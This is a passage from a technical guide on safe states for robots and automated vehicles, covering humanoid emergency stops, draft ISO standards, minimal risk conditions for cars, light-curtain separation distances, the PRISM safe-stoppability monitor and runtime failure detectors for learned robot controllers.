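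Stop categories also fit humanoids badly. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's halt to Category 1, but Category 1 ends with the power off and their robot stays powered, so Category 2 is the closer match. IEC 60204-1 allows only Categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. A humanoid that stays standing under power after an emergency stop therefore doesn't meet the standard, and one that cuts its power while standing falls over. A humanoid could meet the standard safely by moving to a posture that holds without power before cutting the power.

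Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, learned from a bad choice of safe state. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, Agility added an external safety controller to an early model to protect people, but the robot would fall if it had trouble communicating with that controller, and the fall could hurt someone. Agility then put a safety controller on board and added a Category 1 stop, but still kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

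Its newer Digit 5 uses cameras and other sensors to detect people, and can then steer away, stop or sit down, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. Sitting is the most promising of these responses because it lowers the robot's centre of mass and so the energy of any fall. If the posture is also stable without power, sitting replaces an active safe state with a passive one. The designer then has to make sure the robot can sit down before its power runs out. For example, a 50 watt-hour reserve battery would keep a robot that draws 200 watts standing for 15 minutes.

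An active safe state can still be acceptable in principle. An airliner can't become safe by switching off its flight controls in mid-air, so aircraft makers duplicate computers, sensors and power supplies until losing them all is extremely unlikely. A humanoid maker could do the same, but the robot would be heavier and more expensive. The alternatives are to use a wheeled base that stays upright on its own, or to keep people out of the area the robot could fall into.

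### Where ISO 25785-1 stands

Existing standards don't fully cover humanoids in factories, according to a notice from BSI, the British standards body, about a proposed new standard. ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, excludes robots that have to balance. ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they move on two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means the committee had begun consulting its members. It still needs a wider vote and final approval. Novanta, a parts supplier that belongs to the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*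 (2026) that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. If the group keeps to that schedule, the standard will appear in about mid-2028.

The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. It also deals only with the robot. ISO plans a separate Part 2 for integrators, who decide where the robot works and who may stand near it. Until both parts exist, integrators have no agreed test for a humanoid's safe state and have to justify it with a risk assessment of the particular site.

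China's industry ministry has invited comments from 3 to 9 December on plans for nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety, according to the Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026). These are still plans to write standards, so designers cannot build to them yet.

### The stopped car

A car stays upright without power, so the difficulty in choosing its safe state is where it should stop. ISO 23793-1, a standard on emergency stopping by automated vehicles (ISO, 2024), defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition comes from SAE J3016, a vocabulary for automated driving published by the engineering society SAE.

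The right minimal risk condition depends on the vehicle and the fault. In the examples in *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), from the EU-funded glossary CCAM Taxonomy, a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop immediately.

This flexibility allows a weak system to set its own standard. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes about automated driving, proposed a remedy in an article for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. It separates two conditions:

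- The attainable minimal risk condition is the one the vehicle can reach given every current limitation, including those of the driving system.
- The expected minimal risk condition is the one it should reach given the limitations of the road and the rest of the vehicle, but not those of the driving system.

Smith's three examples all end with a car stopped in a traffic lane:

| What happened | Attainable | Expected | Has the driving system failed? |
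|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft, which carries power to the wheels, breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane | No |
| A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane | No |
| A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, so the system cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder | Yes |

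The car's response may well be the best available after it hits the deer, but Smith still considers it a failure because the car could have reached the shoulder if the driving system had kept working. A designer can prepare for the loss of a sensor by fitting another elsewhere. Likewise, a car with too little backup power should still reach the shoulder when its main supply fails.

Without this distinction, the line between SAE's automation levels 3 and 4 disappears. At level 3, the system drives but a person must take over when asked. At level 4, the system must reach a minimal risk condition without help. If that condition is whatever the car can manage, a car that can only stop in its own lane meets it every time. Any car that reliably stops would therefore count as level 4, and level 3 would be empty. Yet Smith notes that the standard example of level 3 is a car that stops when its driver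 fails to respond but does not consistently reach the shoulder. Smith would instead require the car to stop outside the traffic lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it.

Smith concedes that it can be hard to separate the driving system from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator, for example, might belong to either. The separation is harder still in a humanoid, whose balancing software and legs are useless without each other. The distinction still helps a buyer. A humanoid that collapses when its main computer crashes has reached its attainable state, but a buyer could reasonably expect it to sit down.

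ISO 23793-1 mainly describes what is attainable. It divides stops into those in a traffic lane and those on the road shoulder, and its first part sets requirements and tests for the two simplest:

- In a straight stop (type 1), the car slows without steering to follow the road.
- In an in-lane stop (type 2), the car steers to stay in its lane as it slows.

Stopping in a straight line can take a car out of its lane on a bend. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s (45 mph) needs 50 m to stop. If it goes straight where the road curves with a radius of 300 m, it ends up about 4 m to the side, which is more than the width of a typical lane. This could put the car into oncoming traffic, so a straight stop is a poor choice on a bend unless the steering has failed.

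Under the standard, the car should aim for the safest achievable stop rather than the quickest, and may break traffic rules to make it. Once the stop has begun, the system must not return to normal driving automatically. ISO left out how a system should detect its own failures and decide to stop, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the cases. A car could therefore pass every test of the stop and still start it at the wrong time.

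### When stopping causes the harm

The official definition mentions only the risk of a crash. A stopped car can also delay an ambulance or block a street. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected 11 reports of trouble with automated vehicles, most of which involved stopping:

- In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the traffic lanes of San Francisco's North Beach, where the streets are narrow, and could not clear the road.
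- During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.
- In 2025, a food delivery robot got in the way of a fire engine.
- In 2026, a car stopped in the road near a shooting in Austin that killed three people. It obstructed an ambulance until emergency workers steered the car away by hand.

The researchers attribute six of the 11 cases at least partly to planning, the part of the software that chooses a path and a place to stop. They argue that cars should be able to recognise police officers and follow their instructions, with help from remote staff when needed. This would have helped at the Austin shooting. The weather incident has a simpler remedy, because a car that can already pull over could also avoid ramps.

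The cases show that the choice of a safe state must account for people outside the vehicle, including those who never come close to being hit. They do not show that automated cars should stop less often, because five of the 11 entries come from coverage of a single California hearing and the researchers did not count the stops that prevented crashes. Some entries also concern vehicles that moved when they should not have, including one that drove away from police and one that dragged a pedestrian.

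North Beach also shows why a safe state is harder to choose for a fleet than for a single machine. Traffic can often get around one car stopped in a lane, but ten stopped cars can block a neighbourhood. If a single fault can stop a whole fleet, the designer has to judge whether the state is still safe when every machine is in it at once. The same applies to a warehouse where twenty robots might halt in the aisles that people use to reach the fire exits.

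### Safe states for the bracket cell

The table specifies where the arm should end up after a fault in each phase. A hand through the light curtain still causes the ordinary Category 2 stop, and the arm resumes when the hand leaves.

| Phase | What could hurt someone | Safe state after a fault | If the power fails | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera looks into the bin, arm at rest | The arm starts unexpectedly | Brakes on, motors off | No change | Nobody is trapped |
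| Arm reaches into the bin and grips | A jammed bracket springs loose | Stopped on its path, brakes on, gripper unchanged | Brakes hold; arm may leave its path | Worker backs the arm off with the pendant once power returns |
| Arm carries the bracket to the tray | The arm swings or drops the bracket | Controlled stop, then brakes on, gripper closed | Brakes hold, and a spring keeps the gripper closed | Worker keeps clear until the arm has stopped |
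| Arm sets the bracket in the tray | The bracket traps a hand | Stopped; if pressure continues, raised 2 cm; then brakes on | Brakes hold, and a trapped hand stays trapped | A colleague releases the brakes while supporting the arm |
| Worker clears a jam with the pendant | The arm moves while the worker's other hand is near it | Stopped when the worker lets go of the pendant's enabling switch, then brakes on | Brakes hold | Worker withdraws the hand |

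The small upward movement at the tray is the only motion the arm may make after a fault. The arm moves up because the tray is below the gripper and the designer has kept the space above clear. The safety controller must permit this movement and block all others, and the learned controller must not be involved. If the safety controller is faulty, only a Category 0 stop is available. In Smith's terms, the attainable state then falls short of the expected one, so the manual brake release is essential.

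The arm also needs a reduced-speed mode for problems that do not justify a stop. Suppose the camera lens is getting dirty and the gripper has missed three brackets in a row. The arm could drop from its normal 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s, which would cut both its kinetic energy and its braking distance to one-sixteenth, assuming it brakes equally hard. The worker could keep inspecting brackets while someone came to clean the lens.

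Four rules would keep this mode from becoming a way to ignore faults:

- The safety controller enforces the speed limit, since the learned controller may be the source of the problem.
- The mode is available only while the light curtain, emergency stop and safety controller are all working. A fault in any of them stops the arm.
- A lamp tells the worker that the arm is running slowly and why.
- After ten minutes, the arm finishes its current bracket and stops with its brakes on, unless someone has fixed the problem.

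A lower speed helps only where speed is the hazard. A slow arm can clamp a hand as hard as a fast one, so the limits on force have to stay in place. 北京日报 reports that the new Chinese standards recommend that humanoids move no faster than 0.5 m/s near people, about half an adult's strolling pace. That gives people more time to move away, but hardly reduces the impact if the robot falls. A 66 kg robot walking at 0.5 m/s has about 8 joules of kinetic energy, while falling over would release about 520.

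## Checking that the safe state can be reached in time

A safe state is useful only if the robot reaches it before hurting someone. In the bracket cell, the worker's hand keeps moving towards the tray after it breaks the light curtain, and the arm takes a moment to stop. The designer therefore has to put the curtain far enough from the tray that the arm always stops before the hand gets there. A humanoid needs a further check, because in some positions it cannot stop without falling over or hitting something, however much time it has.

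### The separation formula

ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, gives a formula for the distance. Its older and simpler form is:

S = K × T + C

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Separation distance: the shortest allowed distance from the light curtain to the nearest point where the machine could hurt someone | At least 100 mm |
| K | Speed at which the person approaches | 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand, 1,600 mm/s for someone walking |
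| T | Overall response time, from the moment the curtain senses the person until the danger has ended | Measured or calculated for each machine |
| C | Reaching distance: how far a hand can pass through the curtain before the curtain senses it | 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is the width in mm of the thinnest object the curtain reliably detects |

In the current edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), T ends when the machine achieves the "intended risk reduction", which is not always when it stops moving. An arm may be slow enough to be harmless before it stops, and a humanoid may still be swaying after it stops walking. The standard covers people aged 14 and over who walk or reach towards a machine, but not people who run, jump or fall towards it.

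The 2024 edition also has a longer formula, which *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives as S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z. D_DS is the new name for the reaching distance, and Z allows for effects such as measurement error and weakening brakes. Engineers who measure T have to use the longest of ten measurements. The older formula is adequate for comparing machines, but the designer of a real cell should use the new one.

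### Placing the light curtain in the bracket cell

Suppose the curtain and the safety controller together take 0.06 s to command a stop, and the arm then takes 0.3 s to come to rest. T is then 0.36 s, and a hand moving at 2 m/s covers 0.72 m. Because this exceeds 0.5 m, the standard lets the designer recalculate with 1.6 m/s, which gives 0.58 m. C is zero for a curtain that detects objects as thin as 14 mm.

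A gap of 58 cm would use up most of the worker's reach. It might also leave room for someone to stand between the curtain and the tray, which would rule out the automatic restart. The designer can shorten the gap by slowing the arm near the tray. If the arm moves at a third of the speed and brakes equally hard, it stops in 0.1 s. This reduces T to 0.16 s and the gap to 32 cm, which the edge of the bench can fill.

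Some arms can enforce such a limit themselves. According to Universal Robots' *UR10e User Manual*, a designer can set a maximum stopping time, and the arm adjusts its speed so that it can stop within that time. The manual also plots stopping times for the base, shoulder and elbow joints at different loads. The designer should use the figures for the heaviest load the arm will carry, including the weight of the gripper.

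### The time budget of a humanoid

The same calculation is much less favourable for the small Unitree G1 humanoid that Ding and colleagues tested at Siemens. The robot works in an area of 3 m by 1.5 m. A conveyor encloses most of it, and a light curtain guards the open side. When someone breaks the curtain, the safety controller sends a stop command by radio, and the robot's balancing software brings it to a standstill.

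| Step | Shortest (ms) | Longest in normal operation (ms) | Longest if the radio link fails (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Safety controller completes its scan | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| Radio carries the command | 30 | 39 | 192 |
| Robot receives the command | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Robot stops | 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
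| Total | 365 | 1,120 | 1,273 |

At best, the humanoid stops about as quickly as the arm in the bracket cell. But the separation formula uses the worst-case time, which Ding and colleagues put at about 1.1 s. That total includes the 39 ms radio delay, so it holds only while the radio link works.

The 192 ms in the last column is the limit of a watchdog, a timer that makes the robot stop if valid messages no longer arrive. If the link fails just as someone breaks the curtain, the robot may not begin to stop until the watchdog runs out. PROFIBUS's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016), a guide to the safety protocol that the Siemens cell uses, explains how to allow for this. Designers add up the longest normal delays, then add the largest difference between any part's watchdog limit and its normal delay. They add only one difference because they do not have to assume that two parts fail at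 once. Here the difference is 192 − 39 = 153 ms, which raises the worst case to about 1.27 s.

This allowance matters much less in a fast wired system. In one example in ABB's *Safety function response time*, it is 15 ms of the 73.5 ms total. A hand moves only 3 cm in those 15 ms, whereas a person walking towards the humanoid covers 24 cm in 153 ms.

Cutting the watchdog limit from 192 ms to 100 ms would shorten the walking distance by only 15 cm, and ordinary radio interference might then stop the robot more often. In a PROFINET forum post, *Why Should the Watchdog Time (F_WD_Time) Not Be More Than 130%*, PS-cE (2024) quotes the protocol's recommendation that the limit exceed the combined device, controller and transmission delays by no more than 30%. By that rule, a limit of 192 ms suits delays of about 148 ms.

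### How much space the humanoid needs

At 1.6 m/s, a person covers about 1.8 m in 1.12 s and 2.0 m in 1.27 s. Both distances exceed the width of the cell, even before the designer adds C and the distance the robot moves.

C is 0.13 m for a curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide. The robot's own movement matters because it may be walking towards the person. Suppose it is moving at 0.5 m/s when someone breaks the curtain. It continues at that speed for 0.27 s and covers 0.14 m, then slows evenly over 1 s and covers another 0.25 m. The total separation distance is then about 2.6 m:

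2.04 + 0.13 + 0.39 = 2.56 m

Ding and colleagues' own formula for the robot's movement counts the braking phase twice. It multiplies the walking speed by the whole response time, which already includes braking, and then adds the braking distance. This gives 0.89 m instead of 0.39 m, which is a conservative error.

With a separation distance of 2.6 m, a curtain across a short end would leave the robot less than half a metre of the cell to work in. A curtain along a long side would have to stand more than 1 m outside the cell, even if the robot stayed against the opposite side.

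The stopping time may also be longer than the budget allows. Ding and colleagues cut communications by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, disconnecting the wired link or stopping the safety controller, and tested each method three times. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s. Ding and colleagues consider these times consistent with the watchdog limit plus the stopping time, but that sum is at most 1.19 s. If the extra 0.1 s in the slowest trial came from the robot taking longer to stop, the worst case is nearer 1.4 s, and a person could walk 2.2 m in that time.

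Better sensors would hardly help, because most of the delay comes from the robot's stop, which takes longest when one foot is in the air. In normal operation, the light curtain, controller and radio together take at most 100 ms to get a signal to the robot's receiver, so making them instantaneous would save only 16 cm. Ding and colleagues have not yet published a curve of stopping distance against walking speed, so a designer cannot tell how much a slower walk would help.

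A simpler solution is a gate that stays locked until the robot is standing still, so the robot no longer has to stop within the time a person would take to reach it. The gate does not remove the risk of a fall, which the separation formula also leaves out. A humanoid of average height that topples after stopping could hit someone about 1.6 m away.

### The states from which a stop succeeds

The time budget assumes that the stop works. Whether it works for a humanoid depends on what the robot is doing when the stop begins. A robot standing upright with its arms at its sides can stay there, but one leaning over a conveyor with an arm between two posts may hit a post or lose its balance.

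Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the states from which a stop is likely to succeed. They assume that the robot has a fallback controller, which is a separate and usually simpler controller that takes the robot to its safe state when the normal one cannot be relied on. Let x be the robot's state when the fallback controller takes over, including its position, posture and speed. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of a successful stop is:

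V(x) = Pr(x_τ ∈ E for some τ ≤ τ_max, and x_t ∈ A for every t from 0 to τ | x_0 = x)

Here x_t is the robot's state t seconds after the takeover, and τ is the time at which it reaches an acceptable end pose. E is the set of those poses, which for this robot means standing upright with both feet on the ground and its arms in a fixed position. A is the set of allowed states, in which the robot is balanced, within its joint limits and not colliding with anything. τ_max is the longest time the stop may take.

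The safe-stoppable set contains every state for which V(x) is at least α, a threshold the designer chooses. With α = 0.99, the set includes a state from which the fallback controller succeeds 995 times in 1,000, but not one from which it succeeds 950 times in 1,000.

The set depends on the fallback controller as well as the robot. A controller that can take a recovery step will succeed from some states in which the robot would fall if its legs froze. The designer should make τ_max no longer than the stopping time in the separation formula. Otherwise, a state could count as stoppable even though the robot would still be moving when a person reached it. Someone may press the emergency stop at any moment, so the robot has to stay in the set throughout its normal work.

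### Invariably safe states in vehicle planning

Similarly, a self-driving car's planned path may be free of collisions for the next three seconds but end with the car going too fast and too close to another vehicle to avoid hitting it. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff therefore require every plan to end in an invariably safe state, from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely.

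They find these states by working backwards. A car standing still behind a stopped vehicle is safe. Any state from which the car can get there without a collision is also safe, and so is any state from which it can reach one of those.

When the car can only brake, this leads to a minimum following distance. The distance equals the car's own braking distance, plus the distance it covers while reacting, minus the braking distance of the vehicle in front. Suppose a car travelling at 22 m/s follows another at 20 m/s. The rear car reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 6 m/s², while the front car can brake at 8 m/s²:

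22² / (2 × 6) + 22 × 0.3 − 20² / (2 × 8) = 21.9 m

If the gap is 30 m and shrinking by 2 m every second, the rear car has about 4 s before it must act. Pek and Althoff call this the time-to-react. Their full method also considers steering into another lane, which can give the car more time.

An invariably safe state is guaranteed to be safe, whereas a state in the safe-stoppable set is safe only with some probability. Pek and Althoff's calculation may leave out some safe states but never includes an unsafe one, as long as its assumptions hold. It assumes that other drivers obey certain traffic rules and that the car has enough redundant hardware for the planner to ignore hardware faults. The guarantee therefore covers what other road users may do within those rules, but not a failure of the car itself.

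Once stopped, the car also stays stopped without power, while the humanoid's end pose is an active safe state, which takes power to hold. V(x) gives the chance that the humanoid reaches that pose and doesn't cover whether it stays there.

### Switching before it is too late

Once engineers can tell which states are stoppable, they can make the system switch to the fallback controller before the robot leaves them. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, give a rule that the system applies at every control step:

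1. Predict the state the robot will be in if the normal controller acts.
2. Check whether the fallback controller could bring the robot safely to rest from that predicted state.
3. If it could, let the normal controller act for this step. Otherwise, let the fallback controller act.

The rule checks the next state because detecting a failure in the present state would be too late. When a predicted state fails the check, the robot is still in a state that passed it one step earlier, so the fallback controller can still stop it. A robot that starts safely at rest therefore always remains able to stop, provided the predictions and the check are correct. The normal controller can then be an uncertified neural network. In simulated driving, Inala and colleagues found that a car using the rule avoided accidents even when its normal controller did not account for other drivers. Some of these drivers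 were simulated, and others were people using a keyboard.

The guarantee also depends on how people behave. Inala and colleagues assume that other drivers expect the car might brake, and that they will brake or take other evasive action when they can no longer be sure of avoiding a crash. This is reasonable for two drivers at a junction, but in the bracket cell the worker may be looking down at a seal, so the designer should assume that the worker does nothing to avoid the arm.

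The prediction also has to extend far enough to cover the time the check and the switch take. Since a humanoid's small lean roughly doubles every 0.2 s, a delay of 0.1 s lets it grow by about 40%. A bench-mounted arm hardly needs this monitoring, because it can stop from almost any position.

### The PRISM monitor

No practical method can calculate the safe-stoppable set of a humanoid exactly, because the robot has too many joints and its feet and hands keep making and breaking contact with things. In March 2026, Sun and colleagues introduced PRISM, a method for training a neural network to estimate whether the robot can stop from its current state. They used a G1 that picks an object off a conveyor cart, carries it to another area and puts it down. PRISM works in four steps:

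1. Record the robot doing its normal job.
2. Load states from the recording into a simulator and run the fallback controller from each one. Label the state "safe" if the robot reaches its end pose, or "unsafe" if it falls or hits something on the way.
3. Train the network to predict these labels.
4. Find the kinds of states on which the network makes its worst errors. Record more runs, take extra samples from similar states and train the network again.

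Sun and colleagues compared PRISM with even sampling, which takes states at regular intervals throughout each run. They trained and tested separate monitors on simulated runs and on recordings from the real robot.

| Recordings | Sampling method | Training runs | Labelled states | Safe states classified correctly | Unsafe states classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
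| Simulated | Even | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulated | Even | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Real robot | PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real robot | Even | 20 | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| Real robot | Even | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

In simulation, PRISM was nearly as accurate as even sampling on the same number of runs, with about 40% fewer labelled states. With a similar amount of data, it caught more unsafe states than even sampling. Some of that advantage may come from more varied data, since PRISM drew its states from 54 runs and even sampling used 30.

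Sun and colleagues tested the monitor on five real-robot runs that they had kept out of the training data. It missed about 6% of unsafe states and rejected 30% of safe ones. During the runs, an augmented-reality headset supplied virtual obstacles so that the robot would not hit real ones. The recordings show how the real robot moved, but the robot did not attempt a stop from each recorded state, and the labels came from the simulator. The 94.1% figure therefore measures agreement with the simulator, not the share of real stops whose outcome the monitor predicted correctly. Sun and colleagues left switching to the fallback controller for future work.

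The simulator's accuracy matters because some physical details affect how well the monitor works. When Sun and colleagues increased the simulated floor's friction, the share of unsafe states the monitor caught fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. A robot that stops abruptly on a high-friction floor can tip over its own feet instead of sliding slightly. Changing the joints' damping or the motors' control settings made little difference. A factory that lays rubber matting under its humanoid would therefore need to test the monitor again.

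### The claim to meet SIL 2

Safety integrity levels, or SILs, grade the reliability of safety functions from 1 to 4, and SIL 2 roughly corresponds to performance level d. Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor can satisfy SIL 2 because it can catch more than 99% of unsafe states. They reached that figure by changing the score at which the monitor rejects a state:

| Threshold | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states caught |
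|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 62.05% | 99.38% |
| 0.51 | 88.32% | 96.46% |
| 0.53 | 93.58% | 94.05% |
| 0.57 | 98.86% | 81.52% |

All these results come from simulation. The monitor catches more than 99% of unsafe states only at the strictest setting, where it also rejects about 38% of the states from which the robot could have stopped safely. No monitor that Sun and colleagues tested on recordings from the real robot caught more than 94.1%. The scores are hard to interpret as probabilities. Changing the threshold by 0.1 turns a very cautious monitor into a lenient one, which suggests that many scores lie close to 0.5 whether or not the state is safe.

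A more basic problem is that 99% is the wrong kind of number, because a SIL limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour for a whole safety function, as PROFIBUS explains. The limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour for SIL 3 and 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure per million hours, for SIL 2. The underlying standard, IEC 61508, has a separate scale for functions needed no more than about once a year. On that scale, SIL 2 allows a function to fail on up to one demand in 100, which is probably where the 99% comes from.

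A humanoid that handles objects all day needs its monitor much more often than once a year. Suppose it makes one pick and one placement a minute, both actions put it in an unsafe state, and the monitor has one chance to catch each unsafe state. At a miss rate of 0.62%, the monitor would miss about 0.7 unsafe states an hour, which is about 700,000 times the SIL 2 limit. Most of these misses would hurt nobody, because nobody would need the robot to stop at that moment, but the rate of harmful misses would still exceed the limit.

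PROFIBUS also notes that a safety function can have no higher SIL than its lowest-rated device. So even a perfect monitor would not give the G1 a SIL 2 stop if it ran on the robot's unrated onboard computer.

Ding and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in August 2026. They cite the PRISM monitor as a way to reduce the remaining risk, but say that a monitor learned from data does not by itself provide a certifiable argument about failure rates. Three of the four members of Ding's team had also worked on PRISM, so the team was largely assessing its own work.

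### What the monitor is good for

The robot could not have stopped safely from about 28% of evenly sampled states in the simulated runs and 35% in the real robot's recordings, which may be the most useful result for a designer. It therefore spent roughly a third of its normal work outside the safe-stoppable set, although Sun and colleagues describe failed stops as rare.

A monitor that switched controllers at the edge of the set would therefore interrupt the robot nearly every time it picked up or put down an object. Sun and colleagues report that the unsafe states typically occurred when the robot's legs were still and its arms hit something while moving to the end pose. Their fallback controller did not account for the robot's surroundings, so it moved the arms to the same position wherever the robot was.

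The better remedy is to change how the robot stops. A fallback controller could hold the arms still, or retract the hand along the path it came in on, before moving to the end pose. Engineers could then rerun the simulations to see which states remain unsafe, and move the conveyor or change the task where necessary. Sun and colleagues also propose using their results to improve the fallback controller. The monitor needs no SIL for this purpose, because engineers use it during design and can check its output.

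If the monitor also runs while the robot works, the designer should let it trigger additional stops but never block or delay one from the light curtain or the emergency stop. The other safeguards then work as before even if the monitor wrongly reads "safe". A false alarm interrupts work and carries any risk involved in the stop itself.

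## Detecting a fault and choosing the response

The light curtain triggers a stop when a hand passes through it, but it can't detect a welded contactor, a frozen camera image or a neural network that has misclassified a glove as a bracket. Each of these faults needs its own kind of detector. The robot also needs a rule for how to respond to an alarm, because a response that suits one fault can injure someone if the real fault is different.

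### Three kinds of trouble

| Trouble | Example in the bracket cell | Detector | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken hardware | A contactor welds shut | Self-test, or comparison of redundant channels | A fault that develops between tests or affects both channels alike |
| Software that has stopped or lost contact | The vision computer crashes | Watchdog timer | A program that keeps sending valid messages with wrong contents |
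| A learned controller that works as built but is wrong about the scene | The network treats a grey glove as a bracket | Monitor of the controller's uncertainty or behaviour | A mistake that looks like normal work |

In a self-test, the safety controller operates a part and checks the result. It might open a contactor before each shift and read an extra contact that shows whether the main ones separated. A fault that develops just after the test can stay hidden for the whole shift.

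A robot can check for faults continuously by comparing redundant channels. If two sensors on the same joint disagree by more than a degree, at least one of them is wrong, and the arm should stop. Two readings are not enough to identify the faulty sensor, but with three the controller can reject a single bad reading by majority vote. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that redundant parts may share software, communications, calibration or power. If two sensors are calibrated against the same wrong reference, comparing them will not reveal the error.

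A watchdog timer, like the one on the humanoid's radio link, shows only that the sender is still running. A vision computer that keeps resending an old image with a new time stamp would pass this check.

None of these detectors can catch the glove problem, because nothing has broken or stopped. Engineers have to check the controller's inputs, internal calculations or commands for patterns that tend to come before a failure. The PRISM monitor estimates whether a humanoid could stop safely, while the detectors below estimate whether the task is about to fail.

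*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes intervention triggered by uncertainty as immature. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) assessed 324 general-purpose learned controllers against 149 criteria for factory use and found that even the best met only a fraction of them. They graded the controllers with a language model and checked its grades against experts' judgements.

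### How three failure detectors work

Many learned controllers plan a short sequence of motions, carry out the first part and then plan again. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a detector that uses this cycle and calculates two scores. Engineers can set it up without any examples of failure.

One of FIPER's scores measures how unfamiliar the camera image is by comparing the outputs of two neural networks that process the image's features. The first network has fixed random weights, and engineers train the second to copy the first's output on images from successful runs. The two outputs nearly match on familiar images and differ more on new ones.

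The other score measures how much the controller's plans scatter. FIPER samples a batch of plans from the controller for the same image, divides the space around the gripper into small boxes, and calculates the share p of plans that put the gripper in each box at a given moment. It then calculates the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, for each moment and sums it over the plan. If eight of 16 plans for passing an obstacle go left into one box and eight go right into another, the entropy is 1 bit, compared with 4 bits if all 16 land in different boxes. Variance would be a poor measure because it can be high in both cases, even though a controller with two clear options may be working normally.

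FIPER adds up each of its two scores over the most recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds, because an unfamiliar image alone may be harmless.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). They changed things such as block sizes and starting positions to provoke failures. The results depended heavily on how they set the thresholds:

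| Threshold | Failures caught | Good runs flagged | Average time of alarm, as a share of the longest allowed run | Guaranteed limit on false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, varies during the run | 91% | 35% | 30% | No |
| Band around the average score | 72% | 16% | 47% | Yes |
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% | Yes |

The setting with the best detection rate flags more than a third of good runs and has no guarantee. In a task with a 20-second limit, an alarm at 30% of the time limit comes 6 seconds after the start. The amount of warning depends on when the failure would have happened, so a designer can't work it out from the alarm time alone. The real-robot results are also uncertain, since each task had only 20 test runs.

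The detector in *SAFE* (2025) needs access to the controller's internals because it uses a small added network to convert features from the controller's last layer into a failure score. This takes less than a millisecond. The network is trained on both successful and failed runs. The researchers tested it on 13 tasks with a real robot arm, using 30 successes and 30 failures for each, and kept three tasks out of training. In the published examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper, which is early enough to stop the robot from continuing but too late to prevent the slip.

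Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, aim for earlier warnings and use only the motions that the controller commands. ActProbe tracks two quantities:

- **Disagreement between successive plans.** Two plans made a moment apart overlap in time. ActProbe takes the average squared difference between the motions they propose for the same moments. A large value means that the controller keeps changing its plan.
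- **Size of the commanded motions.** Large corrections often come before a failure, while normal work tends to consist of small, smooth motions.

A small network with a memory of earlier steps combines these into a probability of failure. To test early warning, Huang and colleagues compared ActProbe with SAFE in simulation, using only the first quarter of each run, on tasks that neither had trained on. They measured how often a failed run scored higher than a successful one, where guessing would give 50%. Averaged over four test settings, the strongest version of SAFE reached 65% and ActProbe reached 74%, which means ActProbe still misranked about one pair in four.

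ActProbe could miss a controller that reaches smoothly and steadily for the glove. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a detector, Sentinel, that addresses this by adding a vision-language model. The model answers questions about video of the robot to judge whether the task is progressing. Römer and colleagues object that such models are slow and raise alarms only once an error has become visible. In the bracket cell, such a model could detect a glove in the tray, but not in time to protect a hand.

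### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

All three detectors produce a score, so engineers have to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a stated false-alarm rate. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Record 99 successful picks under normal working conditions and note the highest failure score in each.
2. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 5%.
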